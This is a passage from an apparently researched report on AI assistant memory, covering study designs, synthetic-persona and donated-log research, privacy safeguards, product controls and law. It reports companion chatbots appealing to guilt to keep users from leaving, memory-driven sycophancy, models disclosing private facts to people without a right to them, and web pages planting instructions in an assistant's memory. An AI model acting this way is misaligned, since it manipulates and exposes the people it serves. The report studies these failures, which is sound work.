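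Role-play may matter because it lets a companion become the parent or partner that a user lacks. One user wrote on Reddit that feeling cared for by maternal characters made them happy. Loneliness may come before all of these factors. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of students who used a companion chatbot, 90% of whom were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. So if a survey showed that heavy users of memory features were more attached, the reason might only be that lonely people use every feature more.

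To separate these explanations, researchers could recruit people who already want a companion and randomly assign them to different versions of the same app for six months. The versions would vary independently in whether they had memory, a warm manner, unlimited access and role-play. These 16 combinations would not require an enormous sample, because half the participants would have each feature. With 2,000 people, researchers could compare 1,000 who had a feature with 1,000 who did not. Every version would need the same instructions to be personal, because such instructions can have their own effects. Researchers can't randomly assign loneliness, but they could measure it beforehand and check whether memory affects lonely people more.

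A second stage could temporarily remove some companions' memories while keeping their manner of speaking, and change other companions' manner of speaking while keeping their memories. If users are attached mainly because of memory, those whose companions lost their memories should be more distressed. The researchers would have to warn participants and restore the original companions promptly, because the Reddit posts suggest that some people would be badly hurt.

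Pressure would be easier to study than attachment. Researchers could repeat the farewell audit using accounts with no memories, trivial memories, or intimate ones, such as a recent bereavement or a fear of being alone. They could then count how many replies tried to keep the user and how many mentioned something the app had stored. If the accounts with intimate memories received more appeals to guilt, memory would be increasing the pressure, though only an experiment with real users could show whether that pressure made them stay longer.

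## What tests on invented users and anonymised logs can show

In most of the tests of assistants' memory described so far, researchers gave language models the debts, diagnoses and opinions of synthetic personas, which are invented users. Real users may behave differently. Some of the evidence about real users came from donated chat histories after de-identification, which means removing names and other direct identifiers, but those users may still be recognisable.

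### Why researchers invent users

To test whether a product remembers a fact, researchers need to know exactly what the user told it and be fairly sure that it could not produce the fact any other way. Real conversations seldom meet these conditions. Jarin and colleagues considered using public collections of chats, such as WildChat and ShareGPT, for their audit of five products, but these collections typically lack personal details and contain conflicting information. So the team invented personal details with unusual values. They borrowed the idea from security research, where researchers plant an unusual string, called a "canary", in a model's training data to see whether the model later repeats it.

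Invented users also let researchers repeat a test and change one thing at a time. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models the same cases and checked whether changes such as a different system prompt affected the results. A donated conversation records what one version of a product did on one day. If the company has since replaced that version, nobody can find out what it would have answered without its memory.

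Some tests would also be wrong to run on real people. Jarin and colleagues checked whether products still revealed a history of self-harm after a user had deleted it. With a real user, they would have had to give that person's history to five companies to learn whether the companies could delete it.

A random number in the format of a US Social Security number may belong to a real person, so Jarin and colleagues added rules to keep their invented identifiers from matching real ones.

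### Choosing the cases

How often models fail a test depends heavily on how the researchers chose the cases. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that would cause failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a set of memories and a question on a given theme, three other models answered, and a judge model scored how far the answers showed the fault that the researchers were looking for. The software then favoured the cases that had scored highest and generated variations on them, for example by strengthening a belief or rewording the question. (The method, Monte Carlo tree search, is best known from programs that play Go.)

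The researchers tested the top-ranked cases on three models that were not used in the search. They then had a language model add unrelated memories to make each set more realistic. Finally, people checked that every set of memories described a believable person and that every question sounded natural.

The result shows how well models handle these cases, but not how often the cases happen. The human check makes it likely only that they could happen. The search targeted the weaknesses of a few smaller models, so closely related models may look worse in comparisons than they would on neutral questions. Trying the cases on other models reduces this problem but may not remove it.

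Mireshghallah and colleagues had to decide which details belonged in each message, even though they were not searching for failures. With up to 189 details and 49 situations, a single user could require 9,261 judgements. Human annotators would have taken a very long time to make them, so the researchers used GPT-5. It answered ten times from each of the three viewpoints mentioned earlier, which the researchers based on surveys by the legal scholar Alan Westin. A detail counted only if all the answers agreed, which excluded roughly 56 of 147 details (38%) for an average task.

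The violation scores therefore count only disclosures that GPT-5 considered wrong from every viewpoint, and users might object to many others. But the scores could also be too high. The researchers relied on GPT-5 partly because earlier studies had found that models judge privacy either as people do or more strictly. If GPT-5 is stricter even when playing someone unconcerned about privacy, some of the violations would not bother most people. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and agreeing with its own labels may have helped it get the second-lowest violation score.

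Mireshghallah and colleagues used only ten users, to keep the cost to about $100 per model. If we assume that a model's violation score typically varies by 10 percentage points from one user to another, an average over ten users has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests, because every model wrote for the same ten users.

The details are also less varied than you might expect from their number. The researchers built each user's life from three events, such as a promotion or a spouse's affair, and generated details about each event in nine areas of life. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues chose a different benchmark for the main experiments in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) because these details are highly interdependent. If a model wrongly decides that a landlord should know about an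 affair, it may also reveal the legal advice and money troubles that followed, so one bad judgement could count as several violations.

### From failed cases to affected chats

A failure rate on selected cases becomes a rate for ordinary use only when combined with the frequency of such cases. Let s be the share of chats that resemble the selected cases, f the failure rate in those chats, and g the failure rate in all other chats. The share of all chats that go wrong is

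sf + (1 − s)g

In the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, the median model failed 97% of the sycophancy cases. If such cases arose in 1 chat in 200, and memory caused no sycophancy in other chats, sycophancy caused by memory would affect about 0.5% of chats (0.005 × 0.97 = 0.00485).

The rate of 1 in 200 is an assumption, and no published study appears to have measured the real one. Nearly 5% of chats would be affected if such cases arose in 1 chat in 20, and about 0.05% if they arose in 1 in 2,000.

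The 97% is also too high for this purpose, because a model failed a case if any of its three answers was bad, while a user normally reads only one. If the three answers to a case are independent, the average chance that a single answer is bad is between 69% and 97%. With the assumed 1 in 200, a bad answer would appear in 0.34% to 0.49% of chats.

A small share of chats can still affect many people. The median donor in the study by Zaman and Hoque had 75 conversations. If each conversation had a 0.485% chance of going wrong, that donor would have about a 31% chance (1 − 0.99515⁷⁵) of at least one going wrong. Jarin and colleagues cite 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If each had one chat a week with memory on, more than four million chats a week would go wrong at the same rate.

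If memory caused failures in just 1% of ordinary chats, there would be about twice as many of these failures as in the difficult cases the researchers searched for. A benchmark made only of difficult cases cannot detect failures in ordinary chats.

*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) provides some evidence of how far an invented test can differ from real conversations. It tests whether models choose the right way to handle a possible memory: save it, use it only in the current situation, check it against an outside source, or ask the user. Asking the user was the right choice in 12 of the 70 invented scenarios in the main test (17%), but in only 2 of 36 items based on real messages from WildChat (6%). Using the information only in the current situation was right in 31% of the invented scenarios and 58% of the WildChat items.

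The models also did worse on the items based on real messages. With a few worked examples in its instructions, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in 77% of the invented scenarios and 47% of the items based on real messages. Gemma4-E4B's accuracy fell from 71% to 47%. A model that always chose to use the information once would have scored 58%. The set based on real messages is small and only partly natural, since one of the team wrote the possible memories and every item had the same follow-up 30 days later. But the results suggest that accuracy on invented scenarios can be a poor guide to accuracy on real messages, even when the task is the same.

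Researchers could estimate s by drawing random questions from donated histories and asking people whether any of the user's stored memories could mislead an assistant answering each question. Older donations would suit this best, because they still contain the memories.

### What happens before the prompt

Mireshghallah and colleagues put memories directly into the prompt, and so did Pulipaka and colleagues in their main test, though they also report a check in which software selected the memories. In a product, a detail may never get that far. The chance that an assistant reveals it is

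P(stored) × P(selected | stored) × P(revealed | selected)

where the vertical bar means "given that it was". A test that starts with the memories already in the prompt measures only the last term. Suppose that a product stores 31% of details, as Claude did in the audit, selects half of those for a given request, and reveals 10% of the ones it selects. It then reveals about 1.6% of all details, not 10%. The half and the 10% are invented.

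Zhang and Ma (2026), in *MEMARENA*, show how much the selection of memories can matter. They simulated 50 people over 15 days and tested whether one person's assistant would reveal a protected fact to someone who should not have it. Models revealed the fact in 75% to 99% of cases when given the relevant conversations directly, but in at most 19% when they had to rely on more realistic memory set-ups.

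The lower figure does not show that the assistants were discreet, because only 0.6% of the answers that kept the fact private were refusals on the grounds that the person had no right to it. In most of the others, the model said it did not know or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. With one exception, the same set-ups also gave the fact to no more than 3% of the people entitled to it. If a company made such an assistant better at finding memories and changed nothing else, the assistant could disclose private facts much more often to people with no right to them.

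Tests that skip the earlier steps can also be too lenient. Bensal and colleagues found that extraction can keep a user's mistake and drop the correction. A test that starts with ready-made memories cannot detect this error. Hannoon and colleagues point out that Pulipaka and colleagues' test cases contain at most 16 memories, while a product may accumulate hundreds.

Jarin and colleagues tested every step by putting invented users into live products, but this was slow. The models' developer interfaces do not include long-term memory, so the researchers used software to operate the products' websites for about 400 hours over two months. They left out Grok because its bot detection blocked the software, and Mistral's assistant because of its daily message limit. Their two invented users also revealed roughly six personal details per conversation, which few real people would do, and products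 may store more from such conversations than from ordinary ones.

Invented users may also write differently from real people. Zhang and Ma found that their simulated messages were about three times as long as messages in real chats, and contained a question about four times as often. Tang and Guo (2026), in *MemoryForge*, report a closer match. They generated whole life histories for simulated users, and a language model could distinguish these users' conversations from real people's only about as well as chance. But a person might have noticed differences that the model missed. Even if simulated users write like real people, they may not reveal the same secrets or catch the same mistakes in a draft letter.

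### Three claims about safety

When researchers say that using invented people protects privacy, they may mean that the study exposed no real person. Readers may also take them to mean that the method is safe in a product, or that the results predict what will happen to real users. Invented data directly supports only the first of these claims.

Zhang and Ma make only that claim in their ethics statement: "All personas are synthetic; no real personal data is collected or released." They describe their data elsewhere as a controlled set of probes rather than a sample of human conversation, so they do not claim to predict real use.

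In *CUE-Mem*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more careful still, and had more reason to be, because they tested whether a system can infer facts about users from the background of photos and voice messages, such as pet supplies at the edge of a selfie. They generated the faces and voices artificially, which they say greatly reduces the exposure of real people, although an artificial face could still resemble somebody by coincidence. They also warn that a high score is not permission to profile real users in this way. The warning matters because a system that can spot pet supplies in a selfie may also be able to spot a box of antidepressants, so a study that harms nobody in it can still help a company build something intrusive.

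Some of Li and colleagues' items quote real messages, so they could not say that they had used no real people's data. They removed details such as locations and timestamps, but acknowledge that automated de-identification "cannot guarantee zero residual privacy risk". They also say that nobody should treat the scores as permission to deploy a system that writes memories, and that they did not measure whether their approach prevents failures in a real product.

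Tang and Guo call their invented people "entirely anonymized, artificial personas", but anonymising means hiding a real person's identity, and these people never existed. They also offer clarifications about their test materials to "guarantee rigorous ethical compliance", which no clarification can do. More usefully, they identify the main danger, that somebody could use the method to imitate a real person, and ask developers to get consent before modelling anyone real.

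Readers can also mistake a test result for a prediction when a summary leaves out how the researchers chose the cases. Pulipaka and colleagues call the failure rates surprisingly high in their abstract, but explain only later that they had searched for cases likely to cause failures. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem in *CUE-Mem* by saying that they chose their examples of failures to diagnose what went wrong, and that readers should not treat them as estimates of how often it happens.

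### What redaction leaves behind

Donated conversations are more realistic than invented ones because real people wrote them for their own purposes, but the logs can expose those people.

Before Zaman and Hoque analysed the conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the project's software removed names, email addresses and other account details. It then searched the messages themselves, using one program to look for names of people and places and pattern-matching rules to look for information with a regular form, such as phone numbers. It replaced each match with a general label such as "person" or "location".

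Yet Zaman and Hoque report 632 conversations with direct clinical identifiers, such as medical record numbers or full names linked to an illness. They report about 3,270 others that name a particular hospital, clinic or doctor.

The redaction software may have missed these details. A program that looks for people and places could overlook a hospital's name because a hospital is an organisation. Medical record numbers have no standard format, and some donors mixed languages or made typing errors.

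Alternatively, the language model that sorted the conversations may have counted the labels that replaced identifiers as identifiers themselves. If a user wrote "Dr Silva says I need surgery" and the software replaced the name with "person", the model could still have recorded that the user named a doctor. In that case the data would be safer than the figures suggest. The model could also have made simple mistakes. The 632 conversations are only 0.35% of the total, so even a very low rate of false alarms could account for many of them.

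Two researchers reviewed 200 of the model's decisions, spread across all the categories, and found 94% correct. The errors were in borderline cases where users described symptoms and mentioned a local clinic. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 632, but the accuracy figure does not show whether the conversations contained readable identifiers or only labels.

The published examples do not show whether the software missed real details either, because Zaman and Hoque had a model replace real ages, cities and hospital names with realistic substitutes before publication. One example describes a 28-year-old woman in Mumbai with dengue fever, but Mumbai may be a substitute. Counting how many of the 632 conversations still contain a readable name or number would answer the question.

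As further precautions, the researchers ran the language model offline instead of sending the conversations to an AI company, and they published no original messages.

### Recognising people without their names

Even if redaction removed every name, the remaining details could identify someone. Imagine a log from a city of a million people that reveals the user's exact age, sex and occupation. If 1 resident in 80 is that age, half are that sex, and 1 in 1,000 has that job, about six people fit:

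1,000,000 × 1/80 × 1/2 × 1/1,000 ≈ 6

If the log also mentions an illness that affects 1 person in 20, the expected number falls to 0.3, so the user is probably the only match. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the details are unrelated, which is rarely exactly true. But the example shows why deleting a name may not be enough to make a log anonymous.

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory increases this risk by collecting scattered details in one place. One of their altered examples is a single memory that records a user's family farm, age (52) and rehabilitation programme for severe depression. A neighbour might recognise the user from these details.

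Language models have made it easier for strangers to identify people from anonymised text. In January 2026 Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, reported that widely available models with web search had linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work. Anthropic had released the interviews without names. In some cases, the match pointed to a single person. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they describe research that they have also published, whereas a tenant's argument about a boiler leaves fewer public traces. Researchers who release logs now have to consider what someone could infer from them with a model, as well as what a human reader would notice.

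The parties in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI also disputed how well de-identification protects users. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. The news organisations wanted to see how ChatGPT used their journalism, and argued that de-identification and the court's confidentiality rules protected users. OpenAI objected that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that handing them over would invade users' privacy. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

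Both sides had a point. Unlike removing names, confidentiality rules limit who may read the conversations and what they may do with them. But the users had not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read their chats, whereas the donors in Zaman and Hoque's study had agreed to take part in research. In terms of contextual integrity, de-identification can make it harder to tell whom the information is about, but the information still reaches a new recipient on new terms.

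### What each design can establish

Which study design to use depends on whether researchers want to know what a model can do, what a product does, what people tell it, or how it affects them.

| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness | Risk to real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic benchmark (Pulipaka and colleagues; Mireshghallah and colleagues) | Whether a model can fail, and how models compare on the same cases | The failure rate depends on the chosen cases, and the test may skip parts of the product | Very low |
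| Synthetic persona in a live product (Jarin and colleagues) | What a product stores, shows and deletes when researchers know the answers | Few accounts, scripted behaviour, and results that date quickly | Low |
| Donated logs (Zaman and Hoque; Dash and colleagues) | What donors told a product and what it recorded | Donors may be untypical, and there is no comparison without memory | Logs may identify donors and people they mention |
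| Field experiment (Kirk and colleagues; Velez and colleagues) | Whether a change in the system affects what people believe, feel or do | High cost, and often a chatbot built for the study | Participants may be affected, but they can consent and withdraw |

Donors can differ from typical users. Zaman and Hoque note that their donors had to know how to export a chat history. About 77% were under 35, two-thirds were men, and only one was 65 or older. Some may also have deleted their most private conversations before donating. Donors also cannot consent on behalf of the people they wrote about, such as a sister or former partner.

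Field experiments can show cause and effect because researchers randomly assign participants to systems. But they show the effect of memory only if memory is the difference between the systems. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, for example, every group had memory. Researchers also cannot deliberately expose participants to serious harm, such as by sending someone's diagnosis to their employer.

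Researchers could test a safer version of that problem. Participants would use an assistant for their own letters and emails, with memory on for a randomly chosen half, and could read every draft before sending it. Afterwards they would mark any personal details they had not wanted in the drafts and say whether they had removed them before sending. This would measure how often memory puts an unwanted detail in a draft and how often people catch it. Participants would need to be able to report these mistakes without showing the researchers their letters, because otherwise they might avoid using the assistant for anything private.

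## Can memory be limited without losing its usefulness?

To try to keep a personal detail from appearing where it doesn't belong, developers can add safeguards when the assistant stores the detail, selects it for a request or uses it. Safeguards at storage are the most thorough, because an assistant cannot leak a diagnosis it never stored. They can also reduce memory's usefulness the most, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Safeguards at the other two stages keep the detail and rely on a rule, a model or the user to decide when to use it.

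### Rewording the question

Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that checks a message before the user sends it. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, so the tool can predict what ChatGPT would save. If the predicted note is sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

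The researchers tried two versions of the tool on about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. GPT-4o judged the new wording less personal in 94.4% of cases for one version and in every case for the other. Two of the researchers thought the answers stayed as useful for 87% and 91% of the questions. With so few questions, the true failure rate could still be about 8% even after a perfect score. The researchers did not report sending the reworded questions to an account with memory switched on, so it is unclear how much less ChatGPT would save.

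Rewording a question to reveal less may weaken the answer most when good advice matters most. In one sample question, a woman gave her weight, her symptoms and a high blood-sugar result, and asked about diabetes. A general question about diabetes would reveal less, but the answer could not take her result into account. Users also cannot always tell when a detail matters, as with the ulcer and the question about fasting.

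### Keeping the details on the phone

*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets the user write normally but hides sensitive details from the company. A small model on the user's phone finds each detail and replaces it with a label for its category, such as "EMAIL_1" for an email address. The company's computers store and process only the labelled text. The phone keeps a list matching labels to details, which it uses to put the real details back into the reply.

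The researchers tested the software with three commercial or open memory systems. The table shows how often each system correctly answered questions about invented users.

| Memory system | No protection | Details replaced by asterisks | Labels without categories | Labels with categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4% | 38.7% | 58.7% | 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 26.8% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 21.6% | 33.9% | 37.9% |

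Replacing details with category labels lowered performance by at most 1.3 percentage points here, and by at most 1.6 in a second set of conversations. Replacing them with asterisks lowered it by up to 41.9 points, partly because nothing restored the hidden details in the reply.

It is less clear how much the software reduces the harm, because Chen and colleagues measured only how well the phone's model finds protected details. They define privacy risk as the chance that an attacker who sees everything on the company's side can recover such a detail, but they did not measure that chance. The model's best version scored 86% on their own conversations and 94% on the second set, compared with 78% and 92% for the best general-purpose models. Any detail the phone's model misses goes to the company as usual. The surrounding words can also reveal private information, since a company that reads "I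 take DRUG_1 for my low mood" learns why the user takes the drug, even without its name. Most of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops memory software, and others work for the phone maker Honor, so both companies could profit from such a system.

Even if replacing private details with labels causes only a small loss on memory questions, it may cause a larger loss on advice. The model can answer "What condition did I tell you about?" with "CONDITION_1", and the phone then fills in the real condition. But a model that sees only that label cannot warn someone with an ulcer against fasting.

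MemPrivacy would not fix the tenant's letter either. If the model wrote "As I am managing CONDITION_1", the phone would replace the placeholder with "depression" in the draft. The software protects the tenant's information from the company, but the landlord could still read about the depression in the letter.

### Locking away exact details

*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) introduces SP-Mem, a system that adds a decision about what each task needs. When SP-Mem stores a memory, it moves exact private details to a protected store. Searchable memory keeps only a blurred version, such as a range instead of an exact figure. When a request arrives, a model works out whether the task needs a private detail. If it does, the system asks the user for permission to retrieve only that detail. If the user refuses, the assistant works with the blurred version.

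Wang and colleagues tested SP-Mem on 5,400 requests from 100 invented users. In tasks that needed only preferences, such as a taste in food, a model that could read the user's whole history revealed an exact private detail in 16% of answers. With SP-Mem, the rate was 0.33%. When a task needed private details but the user had refused permission, those details still appeared in just over 1% of answers.

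SP-Mem never asked for permission when a task needed no private details, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the tasks that did need them, depending on the model.

The loss of usefulness varied more. GPT-4.1 compared answers in pairs. With GPT-5.2, when users had allowed access to any private details the task needed, SP-Mem's answer completed the task at least as well as the full-history answer in 65% of comparisons. With Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, the figure was 45%. SP-Mem did better at reflecting the user's preferences, perhaps because a short set of notes is easier to follow than a long history. It also used less than a third as much text.

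In the tenant's case, SP-Mem might work like this:

1. In January it stores "The user has a health condition" in searchable memory, and locks away the diagnosis and the name of the drug.
2. In March it stores the debt as "between $5,000 and $10,000" and locks away the exact figure. In May it stores the vegetarian diet unchanged, as an ordinary preference.
3. In November the tenant asks for the letter about the heating. The system decides that the letter needs the tenant's address and asks permission to use it. The diagnosis and the exact debt stay locked away.
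4. In December the tenant asks for a letter about paying the rent late. Now the debt is relevant, so the system asks whether it may use the figure.

This would prevent the worst version of the November letter. But the blurred notes remain searchable, so the draft could still say "because of my health condition", revealing more to the landlord than the tenant intended. Wang and colleagues counted only exact details as exposures, so their test would have missed this. The model might also drop a firm deadline because a note suggests money trouble. The system would not ask permission first, since the model would not need the exact figure.

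### Dividing memory by subject

A simpler approach is to group memories under headings such as health, finance and housing. Hannoon and colleagues had one language model group the memories before a second model answered. The second model still received every memory, and only the layout changed.

They tried several layouts with seven models on the cases that Pulipaka and colleagues had selected for causing failures. The best layout let the sorting model add its own headings, such as "family". It reduced cross-domain leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2% to about 47%. Failures to use a helpful memory also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. So this safeguard did not make memory less useful, but leakage remained common.

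Removing memories had a much larger effect. When the software passed on only memories close enough in meaning to the question, leakage fell to 24.4%, but the models then failed to use a helpful memory in 71.3% of cases. This happens because a helpful memory may not resemble the question, as with a note about an ulcer that is the most important thing to know when answering a question about a fitness plan.

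Dividing memory hardly affected sycophancy, which stayed at about 95%. Even if "landlords never listen" is filed under housing, the model may still treat the remark as true. Headings also work poorly for memories that span several subjects. For example, a synthesis that links the tenant's depression to the debt has no obvious heading.

### Dividing memory by audience

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule based on who was present when the assistant learned something. Let A be the people present when the assistant recorded a memory, and V the people in the current conversation. The software shows the memory to the model only if

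V ⊆ A

which means that everyone in the current conversation was also there when the assistant recorded the memory. Suppose the tenant mentions the diagnosis in a private chat and later adds the assistant to a group chat with the landlord. The landlord was not part of the private chat, so the diagnosis never reaches the model. If the landlord promises in the group chat to send an engineer on Friday, the assistant can remind the tenant of this in private, because the tenant was present for the promise. When the software cannot tell who is in a conversation, it uses only public information.

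In 79 invented scenarios, the software never passed the model a forbidden fact and always passed on the facts it was supposed to. Liu explains that the absence of leaks follows from the rule itself and does not measure how well it resists attackers. The tests also did not measure the quality of the model's answers. Still, withholding a memory is stronger protection than instructing the model not to reveal it, because the model cannot reveal what it has not received.

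The rule does not cover the tenant's letter. The tenant writes it in a private chat, so V contains only the tenant, and the software lets in every memory. A developer could add the intended reader to V, which would keep out the diagnosis. But it would also keep out the debt in December, when the tenant wants to mention it to explain why the rent will be late. The rule would then need an exception for details that the tenant chooses to share.

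The rule only partly protects against planted memories. If a web page plants an instruction in one person's memory, the instruction cannot spread to a wider audience, but it can still influence the answers that person receives.

### Asking before using a memory

An assistant can also keep everything and check with the user when it is unsure. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on what could go wrong. Let p be the chance that a memory does not belong in an answer, H the harm if the assistant uses it wrongly, and c the cost of an unnecessary question. The assistant should ask when

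pH > c

If the tenant would put up with 50 needless questions to avoid one disclosure of their diagnosis, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a wrong disclosure is above 2%. For a recipe that only the tenant will see, a mistake would do much less harm, so the assistant can usually go ahead without asking.

Models do not yet reliably ask when they should. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B only definitions of the four options, it asked in none of the 12 scenarios where it should have. When they added five written rules, it asked in one. With the same rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from six to nine. All four models were better at identifying when to check an outside source, such as for a restaurant's current opening hours.

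The models did worse when they had to choose an action from a list of tools. Gemma4-E4B never asked the user, and chose to save a memory in 41 of the 70 scenarios. The two set-ups also used different instructions, so the tools may not have caused the drop. But a company should still test what its assistant does in the product, since a model that names the right action in a quiz may not take it there.

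The easiest safeguard is an instruction to respect the user's privacy, but it also made GPT-5 withhold details that its letters needed. Mireshghallah and colleagues concluded that models with such instructions tend to share everything or nothing, even though what they should share depends on the recipient and the task. Hannoon and colleagues found, however, that combining instructions with divided memory reduced leakage slightly further.

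### The controls that products offer

Most of these methods exist only as research software. Users of commercial products have simpler controls, and each of them leaves some harms untouched.

| Control | What it can prevent | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat without personalisation | Old memories affecting this conversation, and new ones coming from it | Everything already stored, which can return in the next ordinary chat |
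| Separate projects | Details passing from one project to another | Flattery or pressure within a project |
| Filter for sensitive topics | Storage of a diagnosis | Debts, opinions and signs of loneliness |
| Memory summary | Mistakes that the user notices and corrects | Details that the summary omits |
| Displayed sources | Some hidden influence on an answer | Influences the product does not list |

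A temporary chat is the best of these options for the letter. If the tenant opens one and turns personalisation off, ChatGPT cannot use the diagnosis, the debt or the remark about landlords. The tenant has to type in the address and the date the heating failed, which takes a minute.

The name "temporary chat" can mislead, however. Since August 2026, a temporary chat can use existing memories if the user chooses "Personalized", although Notebookcheck (2026) reported that this was not the default. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular chat, which ChatGPT may then use for memory. OpenAI may also keep a copy of an unsaved temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Claude's equivalent, an incognito chat, can still use the personal preferences in the user's profile, according to Anthropic.

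Filters require no effort from the user, but they address only part of the problem. An assistant can still flatter a user using only their opinions, and a companion can make them feel guilty about leaving without any medical information. Claude combines its filter with notices. Anthropic says that once a user allows sensitive topics, Claude notifies them each time it saves something about one. This lets the user object while they still remember what they said. But, as with ChatGPT, deleting a conversation can leave its memories in place.

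Memory summaries make it easy to see roughly what ChatGPT has stored about a user, but harder to control a single fact. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, the forum thread quoted earlier, a user complains that they can no longer tell the model's stored facts from its inferences. OpenAI's "Don't mention this again" option could even make hidden influence worse. If ChatGPT stops mentioning the debt but still has access to it, the debt might affect an answer without the user being able to see it.

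Showing the sources used for a response is the only common control aimed at this problem. If a note about the debt appeared under the letter, the tenant could ask whether that note had made the letter polite. OpenAI warns that the list of sources may not show every factor, so an empty list does not prove that memory had no effect.

### What happened to ChatGPT's health compartment

OpenAI's health feature is a rare test of whether a popular product can keep one kind of memory separate from the rest. In its January 2026 announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, the company promised that health information and memories would never flow back into other chats.

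The version that launched in July instead let ChatGPT use connected medical records in any conversation, with the user's permission. By default, it asked before each use. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that among people with access to the separate space, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside it, such as when people mentioned food allergies while planning meals. OpenAI decided that moving to another space was an unnecessary step.

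That default changed within two months. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* says that since September 2026, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which allows "low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. ChatGPT can therefore probably read the records often without asking. It does not create memories directly from the records, but it can create them from conversations that use the records. Users who want to keep these memories separate have to set up a project for them. OpenAI kept the old separation for early users' existing health chats, and says it does not use connected records, or conversations that use them, for advertising or training.

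The 70% figure is a good argument against relying on a compartment, because a compartment protects only what people put into it, and this one did not cover most of their health conversations. But the figure does not show that people wanted their health information available everywhere. They may have forgotten about the separate space, or asked about health in the middle of something else.

### Laws that apply to stored memories

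Data protection law governs memory most directly, although it was not written for AI. Under the GDPR, people can get a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, have it corrected, and have it erased on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. Loomba and Leong point out that the data must also be accurate and up to date. A false note that a user's gluten allergy has gone is therefore a legal problem as well as a danger to the user. California law gives consumers a right to correct their data and treats inferences that a company uses to profile them as personal information, so it can cover the conclusions of a memory synthesis.

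The right of access covers more than products show on their memory pages. A company may design a summary that leaves out details, but it generally cannot omit personal data from its answer to a formal request just because the answer would be long or untidy. Erasure can take longer than many users would expect, because a company normally has a month to respond. The audit's finding that products still recalled details 48 hours after deletion therefore does not by itself prove a breach.

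A company also needs a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent, to use data that the GDPR specially protects, including health details. Someone who asks about an antidepressant probably hasn't explicitly agreed to let the assistant remember the diagnosis for other purposes. A setting that the user must switch on, like Claude's, is easier to defend. The GDPR doesn't specially protect information about debt, so it has the same gap as most of the companies' filters.

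People whom users mention have rights too. The sister who had a miscarriage could ask the company to erase what it holds about her, but she would first have to know that her brother had told the assistant about it, and the company would have to find that information in the memory it stores for him.

The United States has no equivalent general law. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, explains that the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers only certain organisations, such as healthcare providers and insurers. A diagnosis that HIPAA protects in a clinic's records may therefore have no federal protection in a chatbot's memory. Some states go further, including Washington, whose My Health My Data Act restricts how companies outside the medical system collect and share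 health information.

### Laws that apply to chatbots in general

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. The ban covers systems that have a manipulative effect even if no one intended it.

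The ban does not mention memory, but memory could make a breach easier to commit and to prove. If an assistant used a tenant's depression to talk them out of seeking a repair, the stored diagnosis would help show that it had exploited a vulnerability. A lawyer would still have to prove significant harm. Keeping someone chatting with a companion for another 80 seconds would probably not meet that standard, and ordinary flattery might not either.

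New York's law on companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Neither limits what a companion may remember. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in many situations, to make clear that the companion is not human. California adds protections for children, including reminders to take breaks. In New York, the definition of a companion includes retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, so memory helps determine which products the law covers.

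Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to regulating how companies use what people disclose. It restricts the sale and sharing of users' health information and messages, and bars companies from using those messages to tailor advertisements. But it may not cover general assistants or romantic companions.

Regulators have also acted against companion makers under older laws. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing people's data, had given them inadequate information and had failed to check their ages. The first finding matters for memory because a company needs a legal basis to store what users say. But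 the decision did not limit how long a companion may remember something or when it may bring it up.

The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.ai, to explain how their companion products affect children and how the companies use personal information from conversations. Such an order can lead to enforcement, but it does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

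### Objections from both sides

Developers can object that strict limits would remove the benefits people want from memory. OpenAI's food allergy example is fair, since a recipe assistant that cannot see health information could suggest something dangerous. People who constantly see permission prompts may also approve them without reading. Companies also have reason to exempt safety from these controls, as OpenAI does by letting ChatGPT use limited safety context even when the user has turned memory off.

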